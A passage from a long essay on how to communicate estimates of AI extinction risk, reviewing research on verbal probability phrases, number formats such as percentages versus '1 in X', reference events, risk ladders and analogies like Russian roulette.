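### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can describe about the same probability and still suggest opposite conclusions. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. A positive phrase, such as "a small chance", draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, while a negative phrase, such as "unlikely", draws attention to the possibility that it won't.

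Researchers ask people to complete a sentence to see whether a phrase makes them think of reasons an event will happen or reasons it won't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 481 UK residents with a flood forecast. Half read that a flood was "unlikely", and half that there was "a small possibility" of one. The two groups gave similar probability estimates, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 97% of the "unlikely" group completed the sentence with a reason the flood would not happen, such as the distance from the river, compared with 20% of the "small possibility" group.

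The choice of phrase also changed what people thought about the evidence. In the same experiment, participants looked at a graph of projected sea level rises and picked an outcome that fitted the phrase. For "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". When a scientist at an imaginary meeting called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

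A percentage behaves like a positive phrase. In another of their experiments, with 802 people, a forecast of a "10–33%" probability of 3°C of warming directed attention to the warming, as "a small probability" did. People also believed that more scientists agreed with these two versions than with the one that used "unlikely", but neither version worried them more than "unlikely" did.

A phrase that makes people believe scientists agree is probably a good thing in climate science, because scientists do agree on the main points. The same phrase could mislead people about AI extinction, since published estimates differ widely. Someone who says "there is a 10% chance" should add that other experts disagree.

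### "Non-zero", "a real chance" and "could"

People who talk about AI risk often say that the chance of extinction is "non-zero". Kent noted with approval that statisticians and scientists sometimes define "possible" this way. Taken literally, the phrase fits LeCun's estimate as well as MIRI's. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Calling the risk "non-zero" rules out only that extinction is impossible, but the phrase is positive, so it probably leaves listeners thinking about extinction.

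"A real chance" is similar to "a serious possibility" and to "a fair chance", the phrase the US joint chiefs of staff used in 1961 when President Kennedy asked them to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success. David Gray, the general who wrote the report, later said they had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Mellers and colleagues write that Kennedy allegedly took it as something better, and the invasion failed. If a worried researcher says there is "a real chance" that AI kills everyone and a sceptic says this is "unlikely", listeners will assume that the two disagree, even though both may mean 10%.

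"Could" can mean that something may happen or that somebody is capable of it. Kent gives the example of a report that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, when there was no evidence that they were doing so. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which can be a claim about how powerful AI will be or a forecast of what it will do. Combining "could" with a number adds to the ambiguity. Headlines at CBS and Tom's Hardware reported a "more than 10% chance" that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, this is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, and the chance that it does so must be lower, but Hubinger's figure was the chance that AI would kill everyone. Most readers probably take the intended meaning from the context. Kent objected to combining expressions of uncertainty in intelligence reports, and pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely"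 each stand for 75%, multiplying them makes "we believe it is likely" only 56%.

### Arguments for each

Words have advantages over numbers. Budescu writes that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which seem more natural, and that most avoid exact numbers because these can imply false precision. A phrase can also cover a group of experts who agree on the general picture but would each give a different number, which is partly why the climate panel uses phrases. The US National Intelligence Council has argued that precise numbers would suggest more rigour than its analysts intend, which is close to Gold's complaint about p(doom).

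Kent strongly preferred numbers, but he saw that some questions have no estimate to report. For these he wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective in front of it, to signal that the matter was important and nobody could give odds. He wrote that this was hard to do, because officials who wanted a figure would ask "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?" or threaten to get it from people who knew less. AI researchers face similar pressure in interviews. When Kent's office had to produce tables of figures that rested on assumptions, it printed a warning over them in red in case the tables became separated from the text. If the Global Priorities Project had put a similar warning on the Stern Review's 0.1%, *The Atlantic* might not have mistaken it for an estimate.

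Evidence on accuracy favours numbers, though mainly for skilled forecasters. Mellers and colleagues describe forecasting tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical questions that would soon be settled, such as who would be the next president of Russia. Researchers rounded more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people to the middle of one of seven categories, like those that American intelligence analysts use. They measured error by the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. Rounding increased the error by only 0.5% on average for untrained forecasters, but by 6.1% for "superforecasters", the top 2%. The superforecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained information that rounding removed.

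Forecasters' precision is a weak argument for putting a number on extinction, because they learned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can build a record on the end of humanity. If Hinton is right that such figures are wild guesses, rounding them to a category loses almost nothing. The better argument is that numbers help people understand each other. The board in 1951 needed numbers, though not precise ones, to notice that 20% and 80% are different opinions. A number also commits the speaker. Kent suspected that analysts liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because these seemed to mean something definite without making the analysts responsible for it.

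Several experiments have found that, on average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. A speaker who avoids a percentage to be kind to the audience may therefore be withholding the format the audience prefers.

Budescu recommends that the climate panel always print a range beside its phrases, but the range seems to convey most of the meaning. In the experiment about the displaced civilians, a range alone conveyed the official meaning as well as a phrase with a range, and both did much better than the phrase alone. Adding a word can even make readers less accurate. When Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, those who read a word such as "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than those who read only the number. Organisations that publish many estimates still have reason to use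 both words and numbers, because their readers get used to the phrases. For a single estimate in an interview, a word adds little to the number, and the wrong word can mislead.

### When a chatbot chooses the words

Many people now ask chatbots to explain risks, so a language model may turn the number into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Each model received 100 sampled probabilities, as if from a forecasting program, and chose one of the climate panel's seven phrases to describe how likely the event was. It also chose one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how firm the forecast was. The topics included floods, cancer, gambling and sightings of the northern lights.

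The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well their stronger phrases matched higher numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's choices differed from the phrases' published meanings by 8 percentage points on average, and those of most other models by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 only slightly. Most of the other models were small, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since, so current chatbots probably do at least as well as GPT-5.4.

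The models did much worse at describing how firm a forecast was. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 on a different measure of uncertainty. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. This failure is the more serious one for AI risk, because a chatbot that calls both the 17% risk in Russian roulette and one person's 17% estimate of extinction "somewhat certain" hides the main difference between them, which is how firm each number is.

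A chatbot that uses the climate panel's phrases correctly can still mislead. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues leave open whether ordinary people understand the phrases as GPT-5.4 does, and the Illinois experiment suggests that they don't. On the panel's scale an 8% chance is "very unlikely", which the median reader in that experiment took to mean 33%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. People who ask a chatbot about extinction would therefore benefit from asking for the original number and who estimated it.

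### What to choose

A speaker who wants to share an estimate should give the number and, if it is rough, say so. Words can then help listeners interpret the number, as long as they convey both the chance that the event will happen and the chance that it won't. "I'd say about 10%, so it probably won't happen, but I wouldn't board a plane with that risk" is clumsy, but it conveys both. "Unlikely" on its own sounds too much like "no", and "a real chance" can mean almost anything. If the speaker's estimate is a wide range, giving the range is more honest than giving its midpoint, though ranges have their own difficulties.

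Someone who has no estimate should say so. Kent's bare "possible" is the right word in principle, but people who have never read him need an explanation with it, such as "I think this could happen, and I can't put odds on it". An organisation that issues many estimates can use a fixed set of phrases if it defines them the way ordinary people use them and prints the numerical range each time.

A campaigner may still prefer "a real chance", which keeps attention on the danger and is easy to remember. But the phrase cannot be used to compare risks, because nobody can tell whether "a real chance" is larger or smaller than the chance of being shot on one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

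## Choosing the form of the number and the events set beside it

A speaker can express the same probability as 10 per cent, 1 in 10, 10 in 100 or 100 in 1,000, and listeners react differently to these even when they could easily convert one into another. Reference events placed beside the number may matter far more than its form. In one survey, a new answer format and a list of reference events together cut the public's estimate of the probability of AI extinction by a factor of 600,000.

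### Two ratios side by side

In 1994 the psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein showed people two trays of jelly beans and let them win by drawing a red one without looking. The small tray held ten beans, one of them red. The large tray held a hundred, between five and nine of them red, so the small tray always offered the better chance. Yet 61% of people chose the large tray when it held nine red beans, and 40% chose it when it held seven. Some said they knew the odds were against them but felt luckier with more red beans.

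Ratio bias is the habit of judging 10 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because the first number is larger. People pay more attention to the count than to the total it is drawn from. The bias also affects how they judge dangers. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) cites an experiment in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high.

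Ratio bias can distort a debate about AI when estimates appear in different forms. If one researcher says 1 in 10 and another says 8 in 100, some listeners will think the second researcher is more worried. Anyone who compares estimates should write them all with the same denominator, or all as percentages.

### One ratio on its own

When people see only one ratio, the bias tends to run the other way. In the 1-in-X effect, people shown 1 in 12 judge the event more likely than people shown 10 in 120 do. Stefania Pighin and colleagues named the effect in 2011 and advised doctors to avoid the 1-in-X format. In 2014 Miroslav Sirota and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the formats in three of their five replications. After pooling their results with the original ones, they concluded that the effect was real but smaller than Pighin's group had reported.

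In later trials with 1,912 people, those who read the 1-in-X version rated the probability higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.36). A random person who read that version would give a higher rating than a random person who read the other version about 60% of the time. The odds ratio for decisions was 1.32, so if half the people who read "10 in 130" would cancel a trip because of an infectious disease, about 57% of those who read "1 in 13" would.

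*The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with real money, in which 1,039 people received £1 each. Everyone chose between losing 5p for certain and playing a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound, an average loss of 5p. Fewer people played when the chance was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". Describing the lottery as tickets in a bowl, or adding a picture of the tickets, did not remove the difference.

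The researchers then raised the certain loss to 6p, which made the lottery cheaper on average, but the 1-in-X wording still made people less willing to choose it. At 7p the effect disappeared. The format seems to sway people who are nearly undecided, but not when one option is clearly better. Rewriting 10% as 1 in 10 will probably not change a settled opinion about AI, but it might sway someone hearing the estimate for the first time.

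*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021), which covers four surveys with 5,520 people in the UK, reports much larger gaps. In one experiment, people imagined being told their chance of dying if they caught the virus and rated it on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". For risks from 1% to 20%, ratings were about 30 points out of 100 higher when the chance was written as "1 in x" than when it was written as a percentage. Compared with percentages, ratings were about 10 points higher for "x in 100" and about 13 points higher for "x in 1,000".

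Some of this gap may come from the slider. A person who reads 12% can move it about an eighth of the way along, but 1 in 8 doesn't suggest a position as directly. Freeman and colleagues worried about this too, so they gave another group an 11-point scale, and the answers hardly differed except at 20%. This is only partly reassuring, since 12% translates to an 11-point scale just as easily. But in another of their experiments, people rated a 12% risk at about 36 out of 100, so most of them weren't just copying the percentage onto the scale.

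Researchers don't know for certain why one ratio seen alone has the opposite effect to two seen together. One explanation is that people who see two trays make the obvious comparison, one red bean against nine. People who see a single ratio have no other count to compare, so they have to imagine the chance itself. "One" is easy to picture, since it could be a single ticket or the listener. Pighin and colleagues mention some evidence for this explanation but do not consider it settled.

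People comparing two risk reductions can also prefer the one written in the 1-in-X format. Pighin and colleagues describe a study in which people chose which of two health campaigns should get a real donation. One campaign would cut a death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". The improvements are the same, but more people chose the first campaign, probably because the number that changed was much larger.

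The choice of format matters to anyone arguing that a policy would reduce the risk from AI. Halving a 10% risk can be described as going "from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20" or "from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100", and the first probably sounds more impressive. The 1-in-X format is almost useless for small cuts. For example, the reduction of 0.1 percentage points that Gowers considers would take a risk of 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10.1.

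### When half of the ratio is missing

Many warnings give only half of a ratio. A headline may give the number of people exposed to a danger but not the number who will suffer, or the reverse. Which number appears can change how safe people feel.

In 1998 the psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi asked Japanese students to imagine visiting a city where an infectious disease was spreading. Some imagined going alone, some in a group of ten and others in a much larger group. The larger the group, the less likely students thought they were to catch the disease, although group size did not affect the danger. Yamaguchi called this the group-diffusion effect. He thought people were applying a useful rule, that there is safety in numbers, where it doesn't hold.

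Price and Matthews suspected a simpler cause. In their first experiment, 29 American students rated their "gut feeling" about their chance of falling ill from bacteria in a restaurant or a chemical in their drinking water. The descriptions gave each exposed person's chance of illness, either 1% or 20%, and the number of people exposed, from one to a thousand. Ratings fell steadily as the number of people exposed rose, even though students could see the probability. Only one student's ratings tended the other way.

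Price and Matthews then replaced the illness with a lottery. Students thought they were less likely to be picked from a larger group whether being picked meant winning or losing $50. A belief in safety in numbers should not make people feel less likely to win money. When the researchers also stated how many people would be affected, the effect disappeared. When they gave that number without the total, the effect reversed, and people felt more at risk when more people were affected. They conclude that people give too much weight to whichever half of the ratio stands out. An Australian study is harder to explain this way. Most people in it rated causes of death as riskier when they read the deaths per year instead of per day, but rewording the sentence to emphasise either half of the ratio made no difference.

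People discussing AI extinction sometimes give the number of people exposed, as in "a danger to all eight billion of us," and sometimes the number affected, as in "800 million expected deaths." If the experimental results carry over, the first might make a listener feel a little safer and the second more at risk. Nobody has tested this for extinction, where a 10% chance of the event is at least a 10% chance that the listener dies. A speaker can state that personal risk directly, which avoids mentioning a large group that might make the listener feel safer.

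### Four ways to write the AI estimate

A percentage, as in "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years," probably makes the risk sound smaller than other formats would. In the COVID-19 study, people rated risks lowest when they were given as percentages, and for risks of 5% or less, their ratings also varied less than with other formats. People also found a percentage easier to understand than a count out of 1,000.

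"A 1 in 10 chance" is likely to sound larger than "10%", perhaps much larger. People also commonly talk about dice and lotteries this way, so most listeners will find it natural. Campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer it. Someone who wants to inform could give both forms, so that listeners aren't left with the impression from only one.

"10 in 100" falls between them when people see it alone. Next to "1 in 10", ratio bias could make it seem larger. Its main advantage is that the speaker must say what is being counted, such as the hundred imaginary worlds. The COVID-19 ratings suggest that the added clarity comes with a slightly greater sense of danger.

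The phrase "800 million of 8 billion" can mislead people into thinking that a tenth of humanity is certain to die. It belongs only in an argument about expected deaths, where the speaker explains that the figure is an average.

Freeman and colleagues recommend giving mainly percentages, with one count of people for balance. For the AI estimate, that might be something like "10%, or ten worlds out of a hundred like ours". Numeracy offers little protection against the effects of number format. In one of their experiments, less numerate people rated the risks higher overall than more numerate people did, especially the small risks, but the choice between percentages and counts affected both groups alike.

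### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

These experiments asked people to react to someone else's number. The format seems to matter far more when people produce the number themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a survey that accompanied its 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which it describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The institute asked 912 US college graduates to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the tournament's two groups, specialists and superforecasters.

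The institute then asked the same people again, showing them ten reference events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

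The estimate for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and the estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300. A government would spend a great deal on prevention if it believed the first figure, and probably nothing if it believed the second.

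The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, discusses the result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who name a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also paraphrases an answer that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave on a podcast when asked about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Khan said she was an optimist, and when pressed on whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She presented this as an optimistic figure, although it is high compared with published estimates.

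### Why the answers fell

The most obvious explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has already seen. Someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" and "1 in 10 million" will look for an answer in that region. The institute tested this in part by surveying people again without the least likely reference event. Several of them chose the lowest probability still on the list. If they had firmly believed the chance was 1 in 30 million, removing one example shouldn't have mattered.

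Anchoring may also have affected the percentages. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement pointed out that a question about percentages suggests an answer between 1 and 99, because people rarely use percentages smaller than 1. If they are right, 2% may be just about the smallest ordinary number the question seemed to allow, rather than a true opinion that the reference events distorted.

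The ratio format could lower the answers even without examples. In another of Freeman and colleagues' experiments, people estimated the chance that various patients would die of COVID-19. Their estimates were highest as percentages, lower as a number out of 100 and lowest as a number out of 1,000. This fits the finding that counts look bigger than percentages, because if "20 in 1,000" feels worse than "2%", a person needs a smaller count to express the same degree of worry. The format effect is in the right direction, but it accounted for at most about a seventh of the variation in people's answers and could hardly produce a 600,000-fold drop by itself.

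People may also not have meant their answers as estimates. Karger suggests that those who picked the lowest number on the list were perhaps telling the researchers that they thought the risk was very low. In that case, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" were both ways of saying "very unlikely". This resembles anchoring, except that an anchored person is trying to estimate the risk and gets pulled off course.

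Finally, people may have understood how large a chance 2% is only after seeing the examples, which would make their second answers better. This is the most favourable reading of reference events, but the follow-up survey counts against it, at least for the people who just chose whichever number was lowest.

The design can't separate these explanations because the second survey changed three things at once. It added reference events, replaced percentages with "1 in X", and asked people who had already answered the question, some of whom may have taken the repeat as a hint that their first answer was wrong. To separate the effects, researchers would need to randomly assign new people to four versions: percentages or "1 in X", each with and without the events. Some readers of the announcement proposed pairing "1 in X" with fairly common events, such as rolling a five on a die or dying in a car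 accident over a lifetime. If answers still stayed low, the format would be the cause.

To tell signalling from estimation, researchers would need to ask each group a different kind of question, such as how much a government should spend to prevent the disaster. If those who answered 2% and those who answered 1 in 30 million wanted to spend about the same, their numbers would reflect the questionnaire more than their beliefs. Karger also wonders whether people's opinions on what to do depend on how researchers ask for the probability.

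One of the institute's employees wrote, in a personal capacity, that the size of the drop had surprised everybody there. The employee thought the drop would probably be smaller among forecasters and specialists, who are more used to probabilities or already had opinions. That may be right, but a reader replied that even a drop a thousand times smaller than the public's would change the conclusions people draw from expert surveys.

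*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* names the problem as one of the institute's research aims. Because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction, researchers try different ways of asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as how many Americans die of bee stings, and see which produces the most accurate answers. By September 2024 a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were doing better than others. Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. Even if it did, a method that helps people estimate deaths from bee stings might not help with an event that has never happened.

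### Making a small chance mean something

Listeners who only have to understand an estimate have a related difficulty. Ten per cent is within most people's experience, but one in a million isn't, and neither is the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman studied this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001) by describing a chemical plant whose accidents could kill people living nearby. They told different groups that the yearly chance of death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

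The groups judged the plant about equally dangerous, even though the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest. Adding a single comparison with the chance of dying in a car accident did not help much. People distinguished between the risks only when they had much richer material, such as descriptions of several accident situations, each with its own probability.

Listeners' difficulty in telling very small probabilities apart is a bigger problem for sceptics about AI risk than for people who are alarmed. LeCun's figure of less than 1 in 10,000 and some effective altruists' estimate of one in a million could differ by a factor of a hundred, but many listeners will hear both as "practically never". Someone who says 10% relies much less on a comparison with another event. A sceptic who mentions lightning only once has probably conveyed only that the risk is very small.

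Comparisons also have to seem relevant to people. When Freeman and colleagues interviewed members of the public about how to explain COVID-19 risks, seven out of eight found a comparison with seasonal flu useful, but five out of six thought the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. Relevant comparisons are hard to find for AI catastrophe, because the dangers with well-known probabilities, such as lightning, hardly resemble it.

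The story attached to a number can also influence people more than the number itself. In one COVID-19 experiment, some participants read probabilities that did not match the patient described. They rated a 0.1% risk of death for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as *higher* than a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30. They sensibly used what they knew about age and illness, but the printed numbers barely affected their ratings. People who already think of AI as harmless software, or as a film villain, may likewise give little weight to a stated 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

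One benefit of comparisons in these experiments was that people seemed to rely less on how a number was written. People who saw only the number rated counts out of 1,000 as riskier than percentages at every risk level. When people also saw the risks for average men of several ages, that gap was statistically significant only for the 1% risk.

A risk ladder shows several comparisons together on a vertical scale marked with familiar risks. The scale can be linear, where equal distances stand for equal differences in probability, or logarithmic, where each step multiplies the probability by the same factor. On a linear scale one metre tall, 10% would be ten centimetres from the bottom and one in a million would be a thousandth of a millimetre from it, so only a logarithmic scale can show both.

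Many people dislike logarithmic scales. Freeman and colleagues interviewed 29 people, including health professionals, and 21 found a logarithmic scale confusing or unfair. One complained that "The 12% has been manipulated to look higher!" In the survey that followed, with 1,820 people, however, those who saw a 12% risk on a logarithmic scale rated the risk 40 out of 100 on average, against 39 for a linear scale, and were no more worried. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic scale, at 4.0 out of 7 against 4.2. Freeman and colleagues report this difference as not significant in their results but as significant in their discussion. A mistake in the graphic ruined their test with a 0.1% risk, so the experiment provides no evidence about very small chances, for which logarithmic scales are most useful.

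### A ladder for the AI estimate

A ladder for "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years" should have steps above and below every estimate it shows, to leave room for people who think the chance is far higher or lower. It needs these steps because some people chose whatever was lowest on the institute's list. The chance given for each real event should also be over ten years, to match the estimate.

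This last requirement changes the familiar figures. For Americans, Mellers and colleagues give a yearly chance of death of 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes, or about 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 900,000 over a decade. Using the yearly figures would put both events almost a full step too low. With lightning, a speaker could also confuse the chance of being struck with the chance of being killed, which differ by a factor of 18. Likelier's *lightning strike*, a page that collects official statistics, puts the lifetime chances at about 1 in 15,300 and 1 in 280,000, respectively. The same page cites an average of 27 deaths a year in the United States between 2009 and 2018, or about 1 in 1.2 million per person over ten years.

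For most of the steps, guessing random digits is a better comparison than any real danger. Someone writes down a string of random digits and the listener tries to guess it. The chance is exact and doesn't depend on country or decade. Each extra digit makes success ten times less likely, which also illustrates how a logarithmic scale works.

| Chance | As a percentage | Chance event | Real event over ten years (US) | Estimate of extinction by AI within ten years |
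|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 90% | Failing to guess one digit | | |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | A coin landing on tails | | |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | Guessing one digit | | Hubinger (slightly higher) |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Guessing two digits | | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Guessing three digits | Dying in a car crash (1 in 940) | |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Guessing a four-digit PIN | | |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | Guessing five digits | | |
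| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | Guessing six digits | Being killed by lightning (1 in 1.2 million) | Some sceptics |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | Guessing seven digits | | |

Only two estimates appear in the last column because most published ones cover a different event or period. LeCun's has no clear deadline, and MIRI's is conditional on what governments do. The car crash figure is the yearly 1 in 9,395 converted to ten years. Over the next decade, an American is roughly a hundred times more likely to die in an AI extinction than on the road on Hubinger's estimate, and about a thousand times less likely on the sceptics' estimate, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000.

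Nobody has tested the ladder, and guessing six digits may feel as abstract as one in a million does. Its real events are risks to one person, while extinction would kill everyone, so the ladder compares how likely the events are but not how bad they would be. It is also a poor way to find out what people believe. Anyone who wants listeners' own estimates should ask for them before showing the ladder, and report both answers if listeners answer again afterwards.

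A speaker can answer the complaint about manipulation by printing a strip of a hundred squares, ten of them shaded, beside the ladder. On the ladder, one in ten is only two steps below 90%, which could make it look close to certain. The strip shows the same chance on a linear scale, and most of it is blank.

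## Comparing the risk to a gamble or a flight

A risk ladder shows only how large a chance is. When Stuart Russell compares AI development to Russian roulette, his listeners also picture a pointless game whose player could put the gun down. Only some of this fits AI, and Russell may not have meant all of it.

### What listeners carry over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the standard account of how people understand such comparisons in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which calls the familiar case the base and the unfamiliar one the target. Listeners match the objects in the base to objects in the target, then carry over mostly the relations between the base's objects and few of their individual attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

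People don't carry over every relation either. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on one another, while the sun's temperature has nothing to do with the orbits.

Because of this preference, people also tend to add a relation to the target when it belongs to the shared system in the base and the target seems to lack it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that such inferences may be wrong and that people need to check them against what they know about the target. Lay audiences know little about advanced AI, so they have little to check these inferences against.

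In the Russian roulette comparison, the player stands for the AI companies, pulling the trigger for building a more powerful system, and the player's death for extinction. The speaker wants listeners to infer that building the system may cause extinction. But in Russian roulette, the player also gains nothing except perhaps a bet, refusing to pull the trigger removes the danger completely, and a click shows immediately that the round was safe. Listeners may assume without noticing that all of this holds for AI, though each point is doubtful.

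A comparison can also draw attention to a difference. Gentner notes that people readily notice how two things differ when they play the same role in the base and the target. A roulette player risks their own life, but Russell describes playing "with every human being on earth," and for many listeners that difference may be the most important part of the comparison.

Surface resemblance probably influences which comparisons people think of. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to write a persuasive analogy about a scenario whose underlying plot matched that of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the plot matched. Planes may come up so often partly because AI and aircraft are both complicated machines that engineers build and companies sell.

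People can find an analogy helpful without learning much from it. In *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* (2017), Raimi, Stern and Maki gave 400 American adults one of four passages on climate change. One compared it to a disease, one to protecting a house against disasters and one to a court trial, while the fourth used no analogy. Readers found all three analogies more helpful than the plain passage, especially the disease. Conservatives who read the disease analogy also agreed more with five of eight statements about climate change, such as that it will get worse if nobody acts.

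When the researchers tested the disease version again with 200 more people, readers still called it helpful, but almost all the changes in belief disappeared. The trial version had a side effect in the first study, where conservatives and moderates who read it agreed less that it is hard to predict when and where serious damage will occur. Perhaps they carried over the idea that a trial ends in a definite verdict.

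### Balls in a jar

Doctors often explain a small chance by asking patients to imagine drawing a ball from a jar. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, tested the effect of this analogy. It led people to rate events as less likely on seven-point scales, whether the event was winning a million-euro lottery prize or catching malaria on a trip to Africa. In a second experiment, about hepatitis A, a "forced" version of the analogy lowered people's ratings but a "weak" version did not.

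The evidence is mixed on whether imagining a jar of balls lowers people's ratings of a risk by making them picture all the harmless outcomes. In Pighin, Savadori and colleagues' *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, 81 patients in an Italian maternity ward read that the risk of malaria on a trip to Kenya was 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000. They then imagined a jar with one red ball and 199 white ones, or five red and 995 white. Their average ratings were 3.7 for 1 in 200 and 3.1 for 5 in 1,000. In an earlier experiment at a maternity ward, 63 patients who read the same risks without a jar gave average ratings of 3.8 and 3.1.

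The jar therefore didn't remove the 1-in-X effect. It doesn't seem to have lowered the ratings either, although comparing two separate experiments is only a rough test. A picture of the affected and unaffected people did remove the effect, which is a reason to print the strip of a hundred squares beside a ladder instead of only describing it.

Comparisons with other numbers can help people tell risks apart, but not everyone benefits. In *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication* (Pighin, Savadori and Barilli, 2013), participants read about a woman whose prenatal test put her baby's risk of a chromosomal anomaly at 1 in 5,390, 1 in 770 or 1 in 110. Those who saw one of these figures alone gave similar ratings whichever figure they saw, though the largest risk is 49 times the smallest. Those who also saw two other risks for comparison gave different ratings depending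 on the figure. In a second experiment that measured numeracy, only the more numerate participants benefited from the comparisons.

So the people who most need help with a sceptic's one in a million may get the least from a couple of reference events.

### Comparing unrelated risks

Covello, Slovic and Sandman's *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual published by the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1988, advises factory managers on how to explain risks to their neighbours. Its section *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how acceptable the public would find them. The table gives an example from each rank and a similar comparison for AI.

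| Rank | Example from the manual | Similar comparison for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The company's estimate beside the government's and an environmental group's | Hubinger's estimate beside LeCun's |
| 2 | The risk with new emission controls and without them | The risk of extinction with a pause in development and without one |
| 3 | One chemical's share of all lung cancer risk | AI's share of the risk of extinction from all causes |
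| 4 | The chemical beside radon, another cause of lung cancer | AI beside an asteroid strike or nuclear war |
| 5 (worst) | The factory's emissions beside driving to the meeting | AI beside a plane crash, Russian roulette or lightning |

Almost every popular comparison for AI risk belongs in the manual's lowest rank. According to the manual, people see such comparisons as an attempt to decide for them which risks they should accept. A manager who tells a public meeting that the emissions are less dangerous than the drive there seems to be claiming that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. In Gentner's terms, the audience adds an inference that the manager may not have meant. The manual rates a comparison with peanut butter, which contains small amounts of a natural poison, as equally bad or worse, because people don't think of peanut butter as risky.

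Covello and colleagues based this ranking on experience, not experiments. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge the manual's 14 example statements. They found no correlation between the ranking and the groups' judgments.

Two of the manual's authors replied in Slovic, Kraus and Covello's *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They said they were surprised that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well. They pointed out that the statement in question said explicitly that it was only meant to put the risk in context, and that participants had imagined advising a friendly manager in a calm town. They expected an angry audience to react worse.

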